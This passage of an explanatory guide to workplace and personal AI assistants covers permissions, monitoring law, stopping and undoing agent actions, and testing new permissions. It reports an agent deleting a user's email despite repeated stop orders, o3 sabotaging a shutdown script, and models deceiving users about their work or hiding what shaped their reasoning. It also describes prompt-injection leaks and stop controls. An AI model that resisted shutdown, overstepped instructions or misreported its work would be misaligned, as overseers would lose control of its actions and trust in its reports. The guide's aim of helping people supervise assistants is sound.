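She also puts a notice on the practice's website and in the waiting room saying that an AI assistant reads the practice's email. Patients who don't want that can phone, or write to a second address that she hasn't connected to the assistant. A few probably will, and she has to answer those messages herself.

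## Using an assistant at work

The physiotherapist owns her practice's data, directs the assistant and sets its limits. But in most jobs, the employer owns the email and files, the employee tells the assistant what to do, and an administrator sets the rules for every assistant the staff use.

### When the employee and the administrator disagree

An employee can usually restrict her assistant further than the administrator has, but she can't lift the administrator's limits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists what administrators can manage for dots, including who may have one, what its cloud computer can do and which apps it can connect to. Since June 2026 administrators have also been able to choose when ChatGPT must ask staff before using a connected app, according to OpenAI (2026).

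| What the employee wants | What the administrator has chosen | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| To connect a private file-storage account | That app is off | The assistant can't read it |
| To let the assistant use an app without asking | The app always needs approval | It keeps asking |
| To hide a conversation by locking it | The company exports its message logs | It leaves her chat history but stays in the logs |
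| Not to have a dot | Dots are on for everyone | She has none unless she creates one |

The third row is the easiest to misunderstand. A locked chat remains in the logs available to the employer, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), even though opening it requires a PIN or the device's own authentication.

An employee can read and delete what her assistant remembers, but since 2024 OpenAI has let the owners of a company's workspace export memories along with conversations and files. If she deletes an embarrassing entry, the company may still have a copy from an earlier export.

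### Borrowed access or a separate account

An assistant at work can use the employee's own permissions, which engineers call delegated access, or have its own account. Suppose Priya, a buyer at a furniture maker with 200 staff, wants a weekly list of late deliveries and a reminder sent to each late supplier.

| Step | With Priya's permissions | With a separate account |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Priya signs in and approves the connection | The administrator creates an account and opens two folders to it |
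| Search | It can search everything she can open, including her appraisals | It can search the delivery notes and the supplier list |
| Reminder | It writes from Priya's address | It writes from its own address |
| Log | The email system may record only Priya's name | The email system records the assistant's name |
| Priya leaves | It stops when the company closes her account | It keeps running until somebody closes its account |

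Borrowed access takes a minute to set up and suits unpredictable work, such as answering whatever arrives in Priya's inbox. But a mistake can affect everything she has access to, and afterwards the company may struggle to tell her actions from the assistant's. A separate account limits the damage and gives a clearer record. It also creates work for the administrator, who has to grant access to another folder each time the job changes and remember to close the account when the job ends.

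A separate account can still expose private information if several people share the assistant. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that a team builds once and uses together. In ChatGPT, such an agent can use the connections of whoever is asking. In Slack, a workplace chat service, it generally relies on a shared connection because Slack can't pause the task while each person logs in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). If that connection can open the supplier contracts, an intern who can't open them could still get a supplier's prices by asking the agent. OpenAI keeps the agent's memory separate for each Slack channel, but this doesn't change which files the shared connection can open. The agent should have access only to what everyone in the channel may see.

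### Files nobody had been finding

An assistant that uses an employee's permissions can open any file shared with her by mistake. Suppose that in 2021 someone in the personnel department at Priya's company gave all staff access to a site with a payroll folder, because one new manager needed it. People rarely search for files they don't know exist, so nobody noticed. When Priya asks her assistant how to prepare for her pay review, it searches by meaning, finds the payroll spreadsheet, which she is technically allowed to open, and includes her colleagues' salaries in its answer.

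Some invented rates show how much difference search can make. If each of the 200 employees has a one-in-1,000 chance of stumbling on the folder in a given year, the chance that anybody does is about 18%. If each employee's assistant runs four searches per working day, the total is about 200,000 searches a year. Even if only one search in 100,000 returns the folder, the chance that somebody sees it rises to 86%.

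When companies introduced Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from whatever the employee can open, some found that employees had access to more than they should. *The Great SaaS Data Exposure* (2022), a report by the security company Varonis, estimated that about a tenth of an average company's cloud data was open to every employee. In November 2024 a Microsoft employee told Business Insider that ordinary staff at some customers could suddenly see their chief executive's email. In a Gartner survey of 132 IT leaders that year, 40% had delayed Copilot by three months or more because of oversharing.

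Varonis sells software that finds exposed files, and Gartner's sample was small. Neither counted how many people read something they shouldn't have. But the delays are good evidence that companies found the problem serious, since they had wanted the product enough to plan a launch.

Microsoft offered administrators a temporary fix that restricts company-wide search, including Copilot's, to a list of up to 100 sites. Files outside the list keep their faulty permissions. Companies can also label documents as confidential and set the assistant to skip them, and OpenAI added a similar control for Outlook email in October 2026. Labels work only if the assistant's software follows them. BleepingComputer reported in February 2026 that a bug had let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential in people's sent and drafts folders. Correcting the permissions is slower but protects the files from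 every assistant, and from attacks like EchoLeak that use an employee's access.

The problem matters more with an always-on assistant, because it also searches when nobody has asked a question. Before connecting one, an administrator can sign in as an ordinary employee and search for words such as "salary", "passport" and "diagnosis". These searches will miss many files, but an assistant would probably also find the ones they turn up.

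### Dots on by default

OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* gives 18 November as the date from which ChatGPT Enterprise staff could have dots unless their administrator opted out, two weeks before OpenAI announced the new default. Each member still has to set up their own dot, as Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026) points out.

Forbidding dots in one group's role may not block them for everyone in that group. An employee can hold several roles in ChatGPT, and *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025), an OpenAI guide, explains that a role allowing a feature overrides one denying it. If the finance role forbids dots and the project-leader role allows them, a finance employee who leads a project can create one. The administrator therefore has to check what each person's combined roles allow, not just the finance role's settings.

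A default like this favours the provider, since a company that never discusses dots ends up allowing them. However, OpenAI has postponed enterprise billing for dots by about eight weeks, to 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026). Administrators can use the delay to find out who has created a dot and what it can read.

A personal dot works on behalf of one employee. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also describes specialist dots for organisations and a plan to bring them to Microsoft Agent 365, where companies register their agents, control their access and monitor them. Registration makes it easier to treat an agent as a separate worker, but the administrator still has to choose narrow permissions for it.

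OpenAI also uses dots for its own work, and Reynar quotes the company as saying that they start investigating a bug as soon as it appears in Slack. The shared agents OpenAI sells to companies need approval by default before they change anything in another system, though whoever builds an agent can change this. Administrators can also set company-wide limits on the details of an action, such as which addresses an agent may write to. OpenAI advises administrators to agree on review, approval and incident response before many people use such agents.

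### Treating the assistant as an insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. The Next Web reported that he also wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models likewise puts human control above finishing the task.

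Companies already limit what trusted staff can do alone. In many finance departments, the person who enters a supplier's bank details can't also approve a payment to that supplier. An agent that reads invoices and can do both might redirect a payment after one fraudulent email. If the company splits the work between two agents and an attacker has a 1% chance of fooling each, the chance of fooling both is one in 10,000, but only if the agents fail independently. Two copies of the same model reading the same email probably won't. Giving one of the steps to a person, or having the second agent check the bank details against an older record, makes the split much more useful.

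The comparison with insiders works less well for detection. Security teams look for unusual behaviour, such as an employee who opens hundreds of files at night, but an always-on assistant may do that every night as part of its job. An employee also risks her career by stealing data, and she is only one person, whereas a flaw in a model can affect every assistant that uses it. Nadella's argument is therefore a stronger case for narrow access than for trusting staff to notice when an agent misbehaves. Microsoft sells tools for managing agents, so it profits if companies agree with him, but the same limits would make sense with anyone's tools.

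### Personal assistants on work accounts

An administrator can limit only the assistants she knows about. When OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, staff could install it on a work laptop in an evening. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* (2026) describes how it uses work tools such as Slack and the code-hosting site GitHub on behalf of the person who set it up. Its activity can look like that person's own. The employer may also have no contract with the company whose model reads the messages.

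*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls such agents insecure by default because one program reads untrusted text, acts by itself, accepts add-ons from strangers and has deep access to the computer.

WIRED reported in February 2026 that a Meta executive had told his team to keep OpenClaw off their usual work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Valere, a software company, first banned OpenClaw, then let its researchers try it on an old computer to look for weaknesses. A customer of the password company 1Password installed OpenClaw on a main laptop, was alarmed by how much it could access, and moved it to a separate Mac mini. The customer also gave OpenClaw its own email address and password account, as one would a new employee.

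Banning software that nobody has checked is a reasonable first response, but a lasting ban works less well if staff have no alternative. Someone who wants her inbox summarised can forward work email to a private account, where the employer can't see or protect it. An approved assistant removes much of the temptation, though there is little evidence on how many people would still prefer their own.

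Personal chats can also move into an employer's workspace. Employees who join a ChatGPT workspace with a verified company domain may have to migrate or deactivate their personal workspace, and since October they have had seven days to do it. Anyone who has told ChatGPT about an illness or a job search should export those conversations and check what will move before migrating.

### What the employer can learn

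An assistant that reads all of an employee's work can put together facts that used to be scattered. It might conclude from Priya's email and calendar that she has a hospital appointment every Tuesday, that she is talking to a recruiter, or that she and three colleagues are discussing a union. A manager would once have had to read thousands of messages to find this out, but now the assistant may already have written a summary that Priya never asked for.

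Without records of what an assistant did, a company couldn't investigate a leak, and Priya couldn't prove that the assistant had sent a message she never saw. For its shared agents, OpenAI gives Enterprise customers a trace of every run, and nearly all log entries become available within 30 minutes. But records collected for security can also help a manager watch people. OpenAI's usage reports now include a version that lists individual users, which a manager could easily mistake for a measure of how hard they work. In 2020, critics called Microsoft's Productivity Score workplace surveillance, and Microsoft removed individual names from the product within days.

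In the European Union and the United Kingdom, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, must tell staff about it, and may collect only what the purpose requires. Consent rarely provides that basis, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, the employer must assess its effects beforehand. The household exemption doesn't apply to businesses.

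The European Court of Human Rights considered such monitoring in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had dismissed an engineer after recording his messages on an account he had opened for work, including some to his brother and fiancée. The court found a violation of his right to privacy because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether he had known about the monitoring, how far it went or whether something less intrusive would have done. A rule against private use of the account was not enough to justify the monitoring, so an employer can't rely on a general ban on private chats to read everything an assistant has recorded.

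Frequent screenshots are especially hard to justify. In December 2024 the French data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring, partly because its software took regular screenshots and counted time without keyboard or mouse activity as idle. An assistant that captures the screen to help the user could produce a similar record.

German labour law gives works councils, the elected representatives of a company's staff, a say over technology that can monitor employees. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The employer couldn't see when or how they used it, so it couldn't use ChatGPT to monitor them. An employer that provides company accounts with exportable logs can't make that argument, so the arrangement security staff prefer may need the works council's agreement.

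American law generally gives employers more freedom, but some states, including New York, require them to give notice of electronic monitoring. Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees when they discuss pay or organise, and an employer may break that law by using an assistant's records to spy on them.

A company can reduce the conflict by publishing what it logs, who may open the records and why, and how long it keeps them. It can also require two people to agree before anyone opens an employee's conversations. Priya should still assume that her employer can read whatever she tells a work assistant. If she wants help with a complaint about her manager, she should use a private account on her own device.

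### When agents leave the checking to each other

If every employee has an assistant and the company adds shared ones, several agents may work on the same job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) used software and consulting tasks to study why a team of agents can act less safely than one agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have seen in groups of people when each person expects somebody else to step in. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

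Adding agents can make mistakes more likely to get through if each agent leaves the checking to the others. Suppose a single agent catches a wrong bank account number 90% of the time. If three agents each catch it only 40% of the time because they rely on one another, all three will miss it 22% of the time (0.6³), more than twice as often as the single agent. If one of the three checks as carefully as it would alone, the team will miss it only 3.6% of the time (0.1 × 0.6²).

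Srinivasan and colleagues found that naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the rest. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work didn't reliably help, perhaps because neither makes a particular agent responsible. The study tested AI agents on set tasks, so it can't show how an office of people and assistants would behave. But people have the same weakness, and naming someone as responsible takes almost no effort.

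### Setting up the two-person practice

The physiotherapist's colleague, who has their own patients, now wants to use the assistant too. So far it has run with the physiotherapist's permissions. OpenAI advises companies to decide, before inviting staff, who owns the workspace, how to group users and what to log. Much the same order works for two people.

1. They choose a business plan and check that its contract covers health data in every feature they will use. With ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI excludes its improved memory and event-triggered tasks from its agreement on health data. Patients' emails often mention symptoms, so the practice would have to turn both off for this work and let the assistant check the mailbox on a timer.
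2. The physiotherapist becomes the administrator. Her colleague gets a second administrator login, so that somebody can change the settings while she is on holiday.
3. Each of them searches the shared drive from their own account. They find a folder of scanned referral letters that anyone in the practice can open, move the letters into the patient record system and delete the copies.
4. They give the assistant its own account, with access to the practice mailbox, the booking calendar and the invoice folder. It gets no login for the patient record system. The assistant doesn't need a treatment history to move an appointment, and if either of them wants a fact from a record, they can look it up themselves. They then disconnect the assistant from her personal account.
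5. They agree in writing that both may read the assistant's logs to investigate a mistake, but not to compare how much each of them works.
6. Neither connects a private assistant to a practice account. The colleague has Muse on an Android phone, so they also turn off notification previews for the practice's email there.
7. They name one person each day to go through the approval list, and the assistant puts that name at the top of the morning brief. If both of them received the list with no name on it, each might assume that the other had read it.

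## Monitoring, stopping and undoing

The practice's assistant now has its own account, and the two physiotherapists take turns checking its work. Suppose the colleague enters a holiday in the shared calendar for 14 to 18 December, and the assistant mistakes it for the physiotherapist's. It drafts emails asking 12 of her patients to move their appointments to January. She approves the list at 7:34 a.m. without noticing the mistake, and the assistant starts sending the emails one at a time. It has sent five when a puzzled patient phones.

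She now has to find out what went wrong, stop the other seven emails and repair the effects of the first five.

### What a usable record contains

| Entry | In this case | What she can tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The scheduled check at 7 a.m. | No outside email started the task |
| Data read | Her colleague's holiday entry and her own 12 appointments | Where the mistake began |
| Action | Emails to 12 named patients, with their text | Whom to contact |
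| Rule or approval | Her approval at 7:34 | The assistant asked, and she missed the error |
| Result | Five sent, seven waiting, one patient has agreed to move | What is left to stop and repair |

If the record listed only the emails, she could apologise to the patients but wouldn't find the calendar entry, and the same thing could happen at her colleague's next holiday. The record should point to the data the assistant read instead of copying it, or it becomes a second store of patients' details. A record of actions won't show that the assistant read an invoice and wrongly ignored it, unless the software also records the items it dropped.

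Dots have an Activity view that lists current and past tasks. Selecting a task shows each step the dot took, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Duet has a task list where users can follow its progress.

Asking the assistant what happened is quicker than reading a log, but much less reliable. The model answers from whatever is in its context when you ask, which may no longer include the steps it took. Muse's explanation to Jason Aten of how it knew about his messages was probably false. Even a model with all its steps in its context may leave out what mattered. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are old now, but OpenAI scrapped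 a model as recently as September, partly because it deceived users about its work.

The software that carries out the assistant's actions should record them, and the model shouldn't be able to edit that record. Records kept by other services are better still. The Sent folder will show which emails the assistant sent, whatever it reports, and a bank statement will show what it paid.

### Five ways to intervene

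People often say "turn it off" when they mean one of five different things.

| Act | What it does to the 12 emails | What continues afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The other seven wait | The task, which may resume where it stopped |
| Cancelling the task | The other seven never go out | The false belief about her holiday, which may start a new task tomorrow |
| Revoking access | The assistant can't use the mailbox | Its memory, and its access to everything else |
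| Erasing memory | Nothing | The emails, and the calendar entry that could mislead it again |
| Reversing effects | The five patients get a correction | The assistant's access and its mistaken note |

She should pause the assistant first, because that takes seconds and loses nothing. Then she can cancel the task, write to the five patients, and correct the assistant's note and the calendar entry. She has no reason to revoke access over a misread holiday, but if she suspected an attack, she would do so straight after pausing.

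The autumn's products support these acts unevenly. A dot's profile menu has Pause and Delete options, and Keverenge reports that users can redirect its work from the Activity view. Pausing doesn't sign a dot out of websites. Xcelcor says that once a user approves a saved login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires. To sign it out sooner, she has to clear the site's cookies in the dot's cloud browser settings. Users have the least control over memory, since OpenAI says they can't currently view, delete or directly change individual dot memories. Turning off Memory in ChatGPT stops ChatGPT and the dot from sharing memories, but the dot keeps those it already has. A user can tell her dot that a memory is wrong, but she can't check whether it has been removed.

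Duet accepts new instructions while it works, according to Pogorelec, so a user can tell it to drop a task. Disconnecting an app doesn't clear what Duet remembers from it. Muse's one-time and time-limited permissions end automatically. Muse users would benefit from learning how to stop a running task, and trying it on a harmless one, before they need to.

None of these controls reverses the effects of an action the assistant has taken. To reverse them, the user has to rely on the service where the assistant acted and on the people the action reached.

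### The agent that kept deleting email

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she described on social media how an OpenClaw agent had started emptying her inbox. Willison reproduces her posts and the text of her screenshot.

The agent had been working well on a small test inbox. Yue then pointed it at her real inbox, which was far larger, and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". A model can take in only so much text at once, and when a long session nears that limit, OpenClaw replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue said compaction lost her instruction to wait, while the agent still had the job of clearing the inbox.

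Her explanation is probably right, though she had some doubts. When someone suggested that other instructions had made the agent too eager, she replied that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and one of its commands included a comment to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that she stopped the agent there by killing its processes. The OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's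 Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails. At least some of the commands moved email to the trash, where Gmail keeps it for 30 days, so she could probably recover much of the lost email.

The agent may not have refused to stop. OpenClaw's software halts a run immediately when it receives certain exact phrases, without leaving the decision to the model. Any other message goes to the model as ordinary text to interpret, and may not reach it in time. Yue's messages don't seem to have matched the phrases recognized at that point, because an update later that month added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that".

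Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports that the agent later admitted breaking the instruction and apologised. It also wrote the rule into its memory, which is better than leaving it in a conversation but still relies on the model reading and obeying it. With read-only access, the agent couldn't have deleted anything, even if the summary had failed.

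### How experienced users supervise

Yue noticed the deletions as they happened, which is more than most users of an always-on assistant can count on. Anthropic published the best figures on how closely people watch an agent that same month, in a study of millions of interactions with its models. jc-aiwiki summarises the results for Claude Code:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
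| Sessions that approve every action automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn is the work done between one user message and the next. In the data on automatic approval, newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. In the data on interruptions, newer users had completed about ten sessions.

Anthropic saw "a steady accumulation of trust" in the agent's gradually growing independence, according to the text of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) carried by The Greek Courier. On this reading, people learn what the agent does well, stop checking every step and intervene when something looks wrong. The higher interruption rate supports this, because someone who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt. People can also supervise at the end of the task. In *Agentic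 Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes programmers relying on evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots, instead of approving each step.

But experienced users may object less often than newer ones, even though they interrupt more turns (9%, up from 5%). The two interruption rates don't measure the same thing, because a user who approves each action can say no when the request appears, while one on automatic approval can only interrupt. Suppose a newer user gets five requests in a turn and rejects 7% of them, the overall rate Anthropic once reported for Claude Code. She would reject at least one request in about 30% of turns (1 − 0.93⁵). Adding the 5% of turns she interrupts, she would object in about 34% of turns, compared with 9% for the experienced user. The five requests are an assumption, and many rejections may concern taste more than danger.

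Later data gives more support to the idea that attention fades. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers missed more of them after many requests than early in a session. But those testers were approving requests, and nobody seems to have planted errors to test experienced users who let the agent run while they watch.

Anthropic also noted that Claude Code asked for approval of everything by default when the company collected the data, so some people may simply have been changing a setting they never liked. People who found the agent unreliable probably also stopped using it long before their 750th session.

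Both readings are probably true of different people, and a count of interruptions can't distinguish them because it doesn't show how many mistakes users missed. The figures also describe someone sitting at a computer. The median turn took 45 seconds, and even the longest one in a thousand took about 45 minutes. An always-on assistant may work all night, while its user is asleep and can't interrupt. She has to rely on reading the record in the morning and being able to undo what it did.

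### Rules for the models themselves

Some providers now publish rules that require their models to accept being stopped. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the October revision. A new section requires the model to support attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down, to make its actions easy to follow, and to report signs that its oversight has been compromised. The model may warn a user that she is making a mistake, but it mustn't replace her decision with its own. Another addition forbids getting around a restriction by delegating the work, which matters for assistants that can start other agents.

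Users can now explicitly set aside the rule that a model should control and communicate its side effects. Previously no user could override it, so the change could weaken protection. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. A user who tells a dot to finish a job whatever it takes may give up this protection without realising it.

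THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft hasn't yet shaped how any Microsoft assistant behaves.

These documents state what a company wants, but training achieves it only approximately. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 some maths problems and warned it that a script would shut it down partway through. Even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. The set-up was artificial and the model is old, but GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, also sometimes persisted with a prohibited action in OpenAI's tests.

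A stop that doesn't need the model's cooperation is more dependable. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one that the company has built for its research systems. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is designed to do the same if the Control Room system itself fails. An agent deleting 100 emails a minute would delete 58 in 35 seconds, and 300 while its user spent three minutes running to another room. Control Room doesn't cover dots, so their users depend on somebody deciding to press the Pause button.

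### Making mistakes reversible

**Delayed sending** gives the user time to change her mind. Gmail lets people undo a sent message for up to 30 seconds, which suits someone who has just pressed send. If the physiotherapist checks her phone every 45 minutes, she has about a 1% chance of looking during those 30 seconds, compared with 67% during a 30-minute delay. She can have the assistant delay letters to suppliers by half an hour, but an offer of an appointment that afternoon has to go out immediately, or the patient may make other plans.

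**Recoverable deletion** means letting the assistant move things to the trash but never empty it. Google offers developers a permission that allows changes to a Gmail mailbox but not permanent deletion that skips the trash. Gmail permanently deletes messages after 30 days in the trash, so a user who reviews it monthly could be a day too late, and reviewing it every two weeks is safer.

**Spending caps** work best when they limit both each purchase and the monthly total. An assistant limited to $60 per purchase can still make ten purchases of $50. Many banks and card companies will issue a separate card number with its own limit. That limit caps what a seller can charge to the card, but it doesn't cancel a contract. If the assistant signs up for a year of software and the card declines the second payment, the user may still owe the rest.

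### Who bears the loss

The law generally treats an assistant as its user's tool, so a user who has let it buy things will probably have to pay for what it buys. In the United States, a contract formed by software can be valid under the federal E-Sign Act, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds. Most states have also adopted a uniform law under which two programs can form a contract that no person has reviewed. A user could still argue that the assistant exceeded its permission, but courts have rarely considered that argument for this kind of assistant.

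Two earlier cases suggest how courts might reason. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading platform had reversed automated trades made at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's highest court refused to treat the trades as void for mistake. It considered what the programmer knew when writing the software and found no knowledge of any error. That program followed fixed rules, so the reasoning may not apply to a language model, whose developer can't list in advance what it will do.

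Credit card protection may not help either. American law caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. A bank could reasonably argue that a customer who gave her card to an assistant had authorised its purchases. She would have a much better case if a thief had taken over the assistant.

Consumers in the European Union and the United Kingdom can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't need to prove that the assistant made a mistake. Exceptions include made-to-order goods and hotel bookings for fixed dates. The United States has no general equivalent for online shopping, so buyers there depend largely on the shop's returns policy.

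The provider is unlikely to cover much of the loss. OpenAI's standard terms for American consumers have capped its liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic's have used the same formula with six months' fees. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap is $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic, and the user must first show that the company is liable. Mandatory consumer law can override such terms, particularly in Europe. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They cover the destruction of private data, so a case like Yue's might qualify if the emails were permanently lost. They don't cover a purely financial loss such as an unwanted purchase.

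The physiotherapist has less protection than a private buyer because she buys for a business. If the assistant orders a $900 treatment couch by mistake, she has no 14-day right to cancel, and a supplier who makes couches to order may refuse to take it back. Her rule that every payment needs approval should prevent the order, but she has already approved one list without spotting the error. So she gives the assistant a separate card with a limit of $100 per purchase and $300 a month, and pays for anything larger herself.

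## Testing the settings and widening them

After the mistake over her colleague's holiday, the physiotherapist has to decide how much freedom the assistant should keep. She has chosen its settings one at a time, so she starts by comparing whole configurations.

### Four configurations

Suppose she answers 20 routine emails a day, and each takes her two minutes without help. All four configurations below include a morning summary that takes five minutes to read. The times are guesses, and the savings on replies already allow for the time she spends checking those replies.

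| Configuration | Likely benefit | Worst plausible failure | Attention per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only daily summary | Catches about 11 of the 20 tasks she overlooks in a month | It omits a patient's urgent symptoms, and she has stopped reading the inbox herself | 5 minutes |
| Drafts only | The same, and saves 25 minutes a day on replies | She sends a fluent draft that mentions another patient's illness | 20 minutes |
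| Action with approval | The same, and saves 30 minutes | She approves a whole list unread, as she did with the holiday emails | 15 minutes |
| Action followed by a report | The same, and saves 37 minutes | Dozens of patients get a wrong message before she reads the report | 8 minutes |

Drafts provide about two-thirds of the possible time savings. Moving from drafts to approval saves only five more minutes, because she still has to read every message. The last step saves another seven, but she can no longer stop a mistake before it reaches a patient. A new user therefore loses little by staying with drafts for a while.

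She can also use different configurations for different kinds of action. The example conversation on Anthropic's product page for Duet shows all four. Duet tells a café owner that an espresso machine will be installed late, drafts refunds for wrong deliveries, and waits for approval before paying a $640 permit fee. It then asks the county for an inspection date and tells the owner it has done so. The division is sensible, but the payment request expires within minutes, which would suit the physiotherapist badly because she may be treating someone for an hour.

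### Settings that can replace one another

Sometimes a less risky setting gives a user much the same help. The physiotherapist's paragraph about when she wants to hear from the assistant can replace some of what it would otherwise infer from years of messages. This works better for some people than others, as Shao and colleagues' tests of the desktop assistant Coco show. For one simulated user, telling the best-scoring model the user's preferences raised its F1 score from 0.14 to 0.73. For another, who wanted help only when stuck, the score fell from 0.39 to 0.31, and letting Coco learn from that user's activity and feedback only brought it back to 0.39. It is still worth describing preferences first, since a user can grant more access later if the timing is poor.

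When delay does no harm, the ability to undo an action can replace approval. For example, the assistant can hold a letter to a supplier for half an hour before sending it, so the user has time to cancel. A payment card with a low limit can replace approval for small purchases. A reply that can contain only a date, a time and an address needs much less checking than free text.

However, requiring approval can't make up for excessive access, because an assistant can leak data before there is any action to approve, as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

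### A trial for each new permission

The physiotherapist would like the assistant to offer cancelled slots to waiting patients by itself. At present it must ask her each time. She tests this one kind of action as follows.

1. She writes down what counts as a serious error: offering the slot to the wrong patient, giving the wrong time, or mentioning anybody's health. If she decided this afterwards, she might be tempted to excuse a mistake.
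2. For two weeks, the assistant records each offer it would have sent, but sends nothing. She handles the cancellations herself and doesn't look at the record until Friday, since seeing the assistant's choice first could influence hers.
3. On Friday she compares the two. She counts the offers it got wrong and the ones it missed. Some differences will be harmless, and in some cases the assistant will have made the better choice.
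4. She emails it difficult cases from a private address. These include two patients with the same name, a request that mentions symptoms, and a message telling the assistant to ignore the waiting list.
5. If it passes, it may send real offers with her approval. She notes how often she edits or rejects one.
6. Once she is satisfied with those, it sends the offers itself and reports them. She changes no other permission in the meantime, or she won't know which change caused a problem.
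7. After any serious error, she requires approval again until she has found the cause.

A dry run can't show how patients will react. A patient may reply to an offer by asking whether her knee is ready for exercise, a question the dry run never covered. The approval stage lets the physiotherapist see such replies before the assistant answers them on its own.

She should also look for old permissions that would make the new limits pointless. When a programmer switches to auto mode, Claude Code drops any earlier rules known to let the agent run arbitrary code. An old rule such as "may reply to patients" would similarly undermine her narrow permission for slot offers.

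### How many clean actions are enough

If each action has an independent chance p of a serious error, the chance of no serious errors in n actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

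Suppose a slot offer saves her just over two minutes, worth $3, and a serious mistake costs $500 because a patient leaves the practice. If p is the probability of a serious mistake, allowing the action saves money on average when 500p is less than 3, so the break-even error rate is 0.6%. To bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 0.6%, she needs 3/0.006, or 500, offers with no serious mistakes.

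The same calculation gives very different answers for other actions, because the number of mistake-free actions needed is three times the cost of a mistake divided by the saving per action.

| Action | Saving | Cost of a mistake | Break-even error rate | Clean actions needed | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm a time (10 a day) | $3 | $80 | 3.75% | 80 | 8 |
| Offer a free slot (2 a day) | $3 | $500 | 0.6% | 500 | 250 |
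| Pay a supplier (1 a day) | $3 | $3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,000 |

She can finish testing confirmations within two weeks. Slot offers would take about a year and payments more than a decade, so she will have to rely on approval and a card limit for payments. Making mistakes cheaper is usually quicker than waiting for more evidence. If the booking system refused double bookings and this cut the cost of a wrong offer to $100, she would need only 100 offers without a mistake, which would take ten weeks.

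A good assistant can fail this test by bad luck. One with a true error rate of 0.1%, well below break-even, has only a 61% chance of making 500 offers without an error. After one error the upper bound is about 4.7/n, so she would need about 790 offers in total. If she changes the settings in response to the error, she should start counting again from zero.

The $3 saving assumes she would otherwise write the message herself. If she is already approving these offers, letting the assistant act alone saves her only the 30 seconds of reading, or 67 cents, and lets through the errors she would have caught. If she would catch 90% of them, the break-even error rate is 0.15% and she needs about 2,000 error-free offers. If she would catch only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, she needs about 300, because her approval was preventing so few errors. But if she reviews that badly, she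 might do better to write the offers herself.

### Where the calculation fails

The 3/n rule assumes that future actions will resemble those in the trial and that errors are independent. Both assumptions can fail for an always-on assistant.

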